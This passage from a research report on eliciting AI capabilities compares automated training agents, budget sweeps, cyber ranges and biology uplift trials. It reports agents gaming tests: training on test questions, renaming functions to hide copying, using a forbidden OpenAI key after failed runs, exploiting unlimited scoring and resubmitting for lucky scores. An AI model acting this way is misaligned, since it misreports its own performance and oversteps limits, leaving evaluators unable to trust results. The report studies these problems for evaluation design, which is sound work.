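A tester could have achieved about two-thirds of the best agent's gain in March just by putting solved examples in the prompt. Base models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format, and examples fix much of that. The agents' training added fairly little beyond what the examples alone would have achieved.

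The developers' versions are an awkward baseline because developers use thousands of hours of GPU time to make a model good at many things, while the agents had ten hours to improve one score. This helps explain why the agents sometimes did better. One agent brought Hugging Face's SmolLM3 to 91% on calling software functions correctly, compared with 84% for the official release. But the best agents averaged only about 5% on competition mathematics, compared with 29% for the developers' versions. Mathematical answers are also easy to check, so having a clear score to improve did not guarantee that agents would succeed.

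The gap has probably narrowed since. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, separately reports newer results for several of the same base models. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score of one, Qwen3-4B, from 4.5% to 36.5%, while the official version scored 44.8%. The agent achieved 79% of the developers' improvement on that model, compared with 36% for the best agent in March, but the March figure is an average over all four base models, so differences between them may account for some of the change. Most of the remaining shortfall was in creative writing and mathematics.

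Automated testing agents also need elicitation themselves. In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's scaffold but only 7.7% in OpenCode, almost no improvement on the base models. Many agents stopped after a few hours. Even when allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped within 10, so the researchers abandoned the longer runs.

Some of the agents cheated. A language model that audited the runs flagged Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March, for 12 violations in 84 runs, mostly for training on test questions or close copies of them. In one case Opus had renamed functions, which disguised the copying. Another agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with an OpenAI key, but did so after several hours of failed training. Flagged runs received the base model's score, so only cheating that the auditor missed could have inflated the averages. An inspectorate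 that missed such cheating could report a breach that had not happened.

Agents have more trouble when they must improve several abilities at once. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), they raised scores on medical benchmarks by 4.3 points and on programming benchmarks by 3.2 points, but lowered scores on mathematics. In 24 of 45 combinations of agent, model and domain, the final model was worse than the model from the round with the best practice score. A tester could avoid this loss by saving every version and choosing the one that does best on separate tasks.

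### Automated researchers and human baselines

The most striking result in favour of agents comes from Anthropic. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a research problem that is itself about elicitation. A small, weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and the researcher has to use those labels to bring out the ability of a stronger model. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

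performance gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. A result of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The copies' work cost about $18,000.

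The comparison favoured the agents in several ways. They started with the researchers' code, and they could invent methods while the researchers only tuned existing ones. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them use the held-out questions for practice. Some agents trained the model from many random starting points and kept the version that happened to score best. Others worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. On a programming task, agents ran the code that the model was supposed to judge. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) states that the team detected and disqualified such entries. However, Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

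Performance on new data is therefore better evidence than the 0.97. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, still twice the human baseline for programming. Another of their methods scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, and the improvement of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method tested the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as one that had recovered only 0.78 of the gap. The trial therefore does not show how well the best method would have worked on a large model.

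People helped the agents a lot by suggesting a different, deliberately vague starting point to each one. Without these suggestions the agents settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human baseline. Agents given more detailed guidance, in the form of a fixed sequence of steps, did worse than agents that chose their own steps.

In fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, added structure has helped agents. *AutoTrainess* (2026) packaged human experience as reusable procedures for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation, and agents with these procedures consistently outperformed agents without them. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists other systems that improved results on the same benchmark by adding structure. The findings may differ because good procedures save an agent from routine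 mistakes, while a compulsory order of work stops it from running a quick check before an expensive experiment. Nobody has tested that explanation directly.

A second Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had a larger human baseline. Agents were asked to train small models out of bad behaviour such as deception and flattery, and 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The paper does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per problem and took the best result. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting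 the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

In 30 runs the agents started from a human proposal, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which is evidence that an expert's first idea adds little when the agent has already read the literature and can test its own ideas quickly. But much of an expert's value in elicitation may come later, in recognising why an attempt failed, and these runs did not include that kind of help.

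In a smaller trial by the same researchers, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its training had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for outside testers, who may need to use an agent weaker than the model they are testing. However, the agent was correcting behaviour, which may be easier than eliciting a difficult skill, and the final scores came from the same kind of audit it had been optimising for.

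### Elicitation without correct answers

All of these agents needed some kind of score, and a score usually requires correct answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method that fine-tunes a model on labels it produces itself. It applies to tasks where the model judges something, such as whether a solution is correct:

1. Give random labels to a few examples. Eight often worked well.
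2. Pick another example and let the model choose the label that it finds most likely, given the labels already assigned.
3. Remove contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question both marked as correct.
4. Score the whole set of labels. Keep the new label if the score rises, and occasionally keep it if the score falls, but less often as the search continues.
5. Repeat this, sometimes revisiting old labels, and then fine-tune the model on the finished set.

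The score in step 4 is:

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. P alone would not be enough because the labels would all be easy to predict if every example had the same one.

The method did as well as training on correct labels at judging mathematical solutions and the truth of common claims. It beat crowdsourced human labels at judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless. It reached 80% accuracy at telling whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with about 60% for people.

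The method fails when the concept the tester wants is not salient, meaning that nothing leads the model to sort the examples that way. The researchers showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and the method did no better than guessing. Its labels were consistent with one another, but they reflected the model's existing criteria for a good poem.

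This could help a tester measure an ability for which few correct answers exist. But consistency can't show which distinction matters for safety, so somebody still has to define the target. If a specialist cares about one detail that makes a procedure dangerous, and the model sorts procedures by how well written they are, the method will bring out the wrong judgement.

### Does skill at tasks carry over to eliciting?

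An inspectorate can't assume that the agent with the best benchmark scores will also be the best tester, though general ability clearly matters. In AppSci-Bench, the weakest models couldn't reliably build working agents and scored zero, and among Anthropic's models the more capable ones did better.

Beyond that minimum, task scores do not reliably predict how well an agent elicits capabilities. In *PostTrainBench*, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking did not improve the base models, despite strong results on other benchmarks. Srivastava and colleagues found that Kimi K3 drew out slightly more requirements than Opus 4.8 but built worse agents, so two parts of the same job can depend on different skills. An inspectorate should test candidate agents on elicitation, using models whose best known performance it has already measured.

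### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures the elicitation gap between agents and experts under equal conditions.

| Study | People alone | Agents alone | People with agents | Main inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PostTrainBench* | Developers' teams | Up to ten hours | None | Developers had more computing and broader aims |
| Wen and colleagues, weak-to-strong research | Two researchers, seven days | Nine agents, five days, with vague starting points | None | Agents had more attempts and unlimited scoring |
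| Chen and colleagues | 28 researchers, up to eight hours each | Five agents, up to 48 hours | Agents started from a human idea | Researchers could not revise their ideas |
| Srivastava and colleagues | None | Up to three hours | Two attempts per task, about four hours each | Few human attempts and different scaffolds |

A fair experiment would give three groups the same model under test, the same access to its weights and tools, and the same number of working hours:

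- **Expert arm.** Specialists in the domain work with engineers who can build scaffolds and fine-tune models. They use ordinary software but no AI agents.
- **Agent arm.** An automated testing agent works from a written brief, with nobody to answer questions.
- **Combined arm.** Equally skilled specialists and engineers direct the same agent.

The difference between the combined arm and the agent arm shows what the experts add. The expert arm is less realistic, but comparing it with the combined arm shows how much the agent adds and whether working with an agent ever makes experts worse.

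Giving each group equal hours would not make the comparison fair, because one agent can run as many copies at once. The organisers should also cap total spending and record each group's best score as its spending rises. All groups would get practice tasks, but the organisers would run the final tasks themselves and reveal no scores until the end. Limiting submissions would be a weak substitute for withholding scores, because Wen and colleagues found that a limit suppressed cheating only when it was set at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. Tasks from a different source would also show whether the improvements transfer.

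Each arm also needs several teams. The two people who attempted the contract task in AppSci-Bench scored 0.43 and 0.66, a bigger gap than the one between the human and agent averages. Based on Liu and Han's calculations, the final test would need several hundred tasks to detect a gap of about five points. The organisers would also have to repeat the experiment in each domain, because an agent that matches experts at fine-tuning might still lack unwritten knowledge of laboratory work.

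Such an experiment would be affordable. Suppose the expert and combined arms each have five teams of two people, and each person works 40 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, wages would come to $120,000 per domain, excluding computing and task preparation.

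## Experiments that vary how much computing a test may use

Any fair comparison of experts with agents has to set a budget for each side, and that choice can strongly affect the scores. Some experiments measure the effect by keeping the model, tasks and scaffold the same and changing the token budget. They show how much capability a test with a small budget misses, and give some idea of whether an organisation could make up for having few specialists by paying for longer runs.

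### How a budget sweep works

Most tests stop every attempt at the same number of tokens and report one score. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI instead let models work up to a very large budget and plotted the score at every smaller budget, which gives a capability curve. If the curve is still rising where the test ended, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

AISI does not have to repeat the test at each budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's technical paper on the subject, recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The curve for tasks with a right answer is then:

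score at budget t = runs that succeeded within t tokens / all runs

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, succeeds after 1 million, 6 million and 40 million tokens, and fails twice. Its score is 20% at a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million.

This method saves money, but it may exaggerate the benefit of a large budget. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, notes that an agent may choose a different strategy if the tester tells it how much it can spend. The early part of a long run may therefore be worse than a run planned for a small budget. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is.

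A tester can use 10 million tokens in series, as one long attempt in which the model can explore and correct its mistakes, or in parallel, as ten separate attempts of 1 million tokens each. Separate attempts help when the model sometimes makes an early mistake and needs to start over. They are useless if the task takes 5 million tokens, because every attempt will run out of tokens before finishing.

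McFadyen and colleagues found that whether one long run or several short runs worked better varied greatly between benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, ten short runs overtook one long run at a total of about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, they did so only at 23 to 30 million tokens. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and some did better with a single long run even at the largest budget.

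### Larger budgets in cybersecurity

AISI and the testing company Irregular published an early study of this kind in March 2026. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a larger computing budget had rarely changed results before November 2025, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps of the agent's loop. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained hacking exercises, only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

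Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. At that rate, another 25 points would require 25 times as many tokens, or 1.25 billion.

AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. Irregular suggests choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for many successes, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that fail anyway. It is a good measure of what an attack would cost. But an inspectorate that chose the budget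 with the lowest cost per success could miss tasks that a model solves only late in a run, and these may be the most dangerous ones.

AISI has also tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many connected steps. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no observed plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the operator. The best run completed 22 of the 32 steps.

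No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI later estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the range, although the original study estimated 14. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. A test capped at 10 million tokens would have recorded no completions for either model.

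By December 2026 AISI had moved on to a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. A mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start, and no security team was defending the network.

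### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI compared how long tasks take skilled people with the fewest tokens that any observed agent had needed to solve them. The comparison covered 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The two quantities were related by a power law:

tokens needed = c × (human time)ᵇ

Here c is a constant, and AISI estimates b at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 times as many tokens if b is 0.7, and twice as many if b is 1.

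Suppose b is 1 and a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens. A cap of 2.5 million gives a 15-minute task ten times what it needs, but the model will fail any task longer than two and a half hours, however capable it is. It would appear to handle short tasks well and long tasks badly, and a tester who looked only at the scores couldn't distinguish the effect of the cap from a real weakness in long tasks.

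The exact exponent is doubtful. AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week of work billions. From a minute to an hour, human time rises 60-fold while these token figures rise about 1,000-fold, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. AISI does not explain the difference. It promised two technical papers. McFadyen and colleagues published the one on scaling across benchmarks in June 2026, but the one on decomposing the curves does not seem to have appeared by early December. AISI also describes its work on the power law as forthcoming.

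The relationship is also too weak to set a budget for an individual task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found only a modest correlation between experts' difficulty ratings and token use on 500 software tasks. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. AISI reduces this noise by using only the successful run that took the fewest tokens, but a tester planning a new test doesn't yet know how many tokens that run will take.

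Benchmarks of very long tasks show how restrictive ordinary spending caps can be. *MirrorCode*, which the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, requires a model to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, and hidden tests check that the output matches. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that this would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 per task, and a $10 cap would have stopped the run after 4% of its spending.

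A single 19-day run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600. Epoch AI now allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt on its leaderboard. Models did not solve everything even with larger budgets, since The Decoder reported a best score of 56% when the benchmark came out. Models may have seen some of the original programs in training, but memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results, because they rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did.

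### The effect on the time horizon

To compare models over time, AISI normally limits them to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons at an 80% success rate. When it tested different budgets, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the most capable models at the time from roughly 2 hours to 14.

If the horizon grows as a power of the budget, with exponent a, these figures give:

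14 / 2 = (50 / 2.5)ᵃ

a = ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65

gain per doubling = 2^0.65 ≈ 1.6

Each doubling of the budget therefore multiplied the horizon by about 1.6. For another recent model, AISI reports that the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, which gives an exponent of 0.60, or a factor of about 1.5 per doubling.

Extending the curve to 500 million tokens, with an exponent of 0.65, would give a horizon of about 62 hours. This estimate is weak because the curve is based on only two rounded numbers. If "roughly 2 hours" could mean anything from 1.5 to 2.5 hours, the horizon could be anywhere from about 53 to 78 hours, even if the formula is right.

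The formula may also be wrong at larger budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but after a certain point each tenfold increase brought a smaller gain than the last.

A more serious problem is that the 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation, because AISI's longest task takes 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time with just 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI had previously said that success rates without the token cap were too high to calculate horizons. The statistical fit behind its later estimate can still produce a number in such cases, but that number depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR similarly warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16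 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The horizon calculation also suggests that tokens are not the only limit on long tasks. If they were, AISI's power law would imply that a budget 20 times larger allows tasks 20 to 72 times longer, but the measured horizon grew only sevenfold. The power law describes the fewest tokens any model used to complete a task, while an 80% horizon requires one model to succeed reliably. Some of that model's failures on long tasks probably have nothing to do with the token cap.

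### Newer models gain more

AISI found that a fixed token budget understates newer models' capabilities more than older models', so it also understates the rate of progress. For models released over the year before its sweep, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

At the smaller budget, AISI had estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the trend were 60% steeper, they would double about every 2.9 months. Over a year, horizons would grow about sixfold on the small-budget test and about seventeenfold on the large-budget test. AISI's two figures cover different periods, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly an unchanged test can come to understate capability.

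McFadyen and colleagues compared successive models on the same tasks. Newer models solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, but did not always need fewer tokens for tasks that older models could also solve. Tests with a small token budget miss much of this progress, because harder tasks often need long runs.

A model's score can stop rising with more computing for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview stopped improving before they reached the computing cap. Sonnet 4.5 stalled near the bottom of the scale, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further, while Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. AISI therefore reports which tasks a model can reach as well as its overall score, and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" beyond which a model reaches no further tasks.

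The evidence that newer models gain more per token is mixed. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found diminishing returns in every period and no consistent trend in the gain per token, although the largest useful budget generally grew. That analysis compared the published scores of many different models, mostly on exam-style questions, rather than giving each model progressively more tokens. It is weaker evidence about long agent tasks than AISI's sweeps, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models gain more per token in every domain.

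More tokens cannot always compensate for a weaker model. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for analog chip layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 using an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 using 34.5 million.

### The importance of checking answers

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using one simple scaffold. Models could submit many answers in each run, and in half the runs they learned whether each answer was correct. The last column below shows how much the success rate rose when the researchers divided the largest budget among ten runs and counted a success if any run succeeded.

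| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Largest budget, tokens | Gain from larger budget, points | Gain from ten runs, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
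| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The gains in software look small partly because testers already use large budgets there. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference.

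The 28-point gain from ten runs on HealthBench depends on someone picking out the best answer, so it contradicts this less than it seems to. The models were poor at picking it themselves. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer in each run, results fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The change made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it. A patient with ten pieces of medical advice also needs a doctor to choose between them, because advice can't be checked by running tests, as code can.

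Feedback also helped on Humanity's Last Exam, where answering repeatedly raised the score by 25 points when models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they did not. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several ways of using the same number of tokens on 15 hard programming tasks. With 5,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 73% by reasoning at length, 78% by making several independent attempts, and 93% by working in a loop with feedback. With only 1,000 tokens, the loop did worst, presumably because it left no tokens for corrections.

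These results don't rule out eliciting medical knowledge with more effort. The models had no tools on HealthBench, so they could not look anything up, and a language model graded their answers. Nearly all the runs ended because the model kept repeating itself, well before it had used its budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing longer runs did not help by itself, but they accept that a different scaffold might produce larger gains.

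### Can computing replace expertise?

AISI's range results are the best evidence that more computing can substitute for expertise. An operator who knew nothing about hacking could have raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens and obtained most or all of the improvement. This is encouraging for an inspectorate, which can buy computing more easily than it can recruit specialists.

But specialists had already built the ranges, supplied hacking tools and given the agent a clear goal. AISI also added software that summarised long histories so that the model could keep going. Allowing more computing does not help if the scaffold ends the run early, as CyAgent did in Lin and colleagues' test on a university network.

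Where a curve is still rising, evaluators can express an expert's contribution in tokens. Suppose experts get a model to score 14 points more than an automated testing agent does, and each doubling of the budget adds 5.4 points, as in AISI's illustration. The agent would need 2.6 doublings, or about six times as many tokens, to catch up. That could be much cheaper than a team of specialists. On a flat curve like HealthBench's, no budget would be large enough.

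The calculation also assumes that the experts keep their original budget. If they also get six times as many tokens, they might keep, lose or extend their lead. These sweeps can't show which, because none includes a group of experts. They establish that small budgets elicit too little, but they do not measure the elicitation gap.

Developers' published scores are also hard to use for this purpose. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that reported results on the five benchmarks and found that 42 did not disclose a token limit. An inspectorate given such a score could not tell where it lay on the capability curve, so it could not fairly compare the score with its own result.

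METR suggests plotting the performance of people and agents against total spending. For most tasks today, it expects agents to do better when spending is low and people to do better when it is high. This expectation is about doing tasks, but if the pattern also holds for elicitation, a comparison at one small budget would make experts look unnecessary. An experiment could test whether it holds by comparing experts, agents and the two combined at every level of spending.

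## Trials and expert red teams in biology

On HealthBench, most of the possible gain depended on someone picking the best of ten answers. Evaluators who test models for dangerous biological abilities have a similar problem, because a computer can rarely check whether a planned experiment would work. They have therefore relied heavily on people, running uplift trials with novices and red teaming with specialists.

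None of this work includes an automated testing agent, so it can't measure the elicitation gap directly. It does show how much a model's apparent ability depends on the person using it.

### Novices who got less than the models could give

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio ran entirely on computers. The 57 participants, who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, worked on problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In one condition they could use only the internet, and in the other they could also use several AI models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

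According to the abstract, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. This figure is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is accuracy with models and p₀ is accuracy without them. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, so novices with models gave roughly three and a half times as many correct answers as novices without them.

That is a large gain, but the models often did better without a novice. The researchers gave them the question sets with a plain prompt and no worked examples, which is about as little elicitation as a tester can do.

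| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (laboratory research questions) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

The comparison somewhat favours the models because it often uses the best one, which a novice could not have identified in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps most on open-ended questions, but the result on Humanity's Last Exam is doubtful. Some participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

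About 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, so refusals don't explain why novices did worse than the models. A likelier cause is that novices sometimes rejected right answers because they couldn't tell them from wrong ones. Most participants tried to verify what the models told them, about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

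As in RAND's cyber trial, the result depends on the users as well as the model, so an inspectorate should also test the model alone, which takes few resources.

Novices using models beat experts on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no access to models, so their scores reflect their own knowledge rather than their skill at eliciting answers from models. An expert using the same models might have scored far higher than either group, or might have overruled the models' correct answers as the novices did.

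### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Answering questions about an experiment is much easier than making one work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study for the research group Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials but no technical instruction. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers.

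Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With nine successes in total, this difference is well within what chance could produce, so it doesn't show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

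Partial progress is more informative. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models did better on 21 of them. People with models also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A huge benefit is therefore unlikely for those models and users, but a substantial one is possible.

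The participants were probably not very good at elicitation. They had taken a four-hour course on using models, yet 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. People who used the models more did no better on the cell-growing task. The models often gave wrong technical details on one of the harder tasks, and a novice may not know enough to notice the errors. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

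The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to an essay for METR by one of its organisers. Developers launched four frontier models while it was under way. A trial this slow can't inform a release decision that a company makes within days or weeks. The organiser proposes instead running one about every six months to check whether the benchmarks used in between reflect practical ability. This would suit models whose developers can tighten safeguards after release, but the results would come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

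According to the essay, trials of expert teams would probably be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is difficult to define when the research is new, and dangerous subjects need closer oversight. No such trial in a physical laboratory seems to have appeared yet. This is a serious gap in the evidence on elicitation, because an expert can notice a model's mistake and ask a better question, and the novice trials can't measure how much that helps.

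### Specialists' ratings and automated scores

The main evidence on expert elicitation comes from developers' own red teams. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports both specialists' ratings and automated tests. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team trying to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. The specialists worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model gave no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time, and 4 means it gave rare insights that few people in the world could supply.

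| Test of Mythos 5.1 | Result | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 as notable |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.58 | Experts averaged 0.22 |
| Predicting how RNA sequences behave | Above the 90th percentile | 57 skilled people who took the same test |
| Ratings by biology specialists | Median of 2 out of 4 | 4 is the level of a world-leading expert |
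| Ratings by three chemistry specialists | One gave 0, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert | Same scale |

Anthropic relied mainly on the specialists in concluding that the model had not crossed the threshold. The specialists found that the model rarely produced new ideas, occasionally misrepresented published findings, and presented optimistic plans until someone challenged them. An automated test with fixed answers would miss most of these weaknesses, because whoever wrote the test has already chosen the problem and broken it into parts.

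However, the automated tests measured how well the model worked alone on well-defined tasks, while the specialists rated how much it helped them with an entire project. The specialists also generally used an earlier version of the model, from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced. The difference between the ratings and the scores is therefore not an elicitation gap as defined earlier.

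*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but questions the evidence on both sides. It notes that fewer than ten experts may have supplied the ratings. Three chemists' ratings ranged from "no use" to "knowledgeable expert", so one more reviewer could easily have changed the overall assessment. The critique also suggests that the automated RNA test may have elicited too little of the model's capability. The model had a budget of a million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had two to three hours, which would cost $300 to $750 at the salaries the critique cites.

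Raising that budget would be an easy check. At the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), 50 million tokens would cost at most $2,000 per attempt, and less if most of them were input tokens. Plotting scores on this test against token budget would show whether the budget had limited the model's performance.

Anthropic also ran an exercise that comes closer to comparing different kinds of elicitor. It paired five PhD biologists with specialists in using language models, and gave them 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from experts, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure.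 The experts' remaining advantage was in noticing small technical problems that the model's answers left out.

This suggests that someone skilled at using models can make up for much of the specialist knowledge a biologist lacks. However, five teams are far too few to measure the difference. Because every team had a trained biologist, the exercise also can't show what would happen if an agent took the biologist's place.

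*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of a later, larger exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Each of the two scenarios had 16 participants, again with a 16-hour limit. Specialists in the relevant viruses submitted the highest-rated report. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report in any of these exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

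Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's decision but doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability, for instance if someone found a way around the models' usual failures. That is a fair criticism of expert red teaming in general, because a few people working for two days will try only a few ways of using a model. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help from a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers.

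### GPT-5.5 and the effect of refusals

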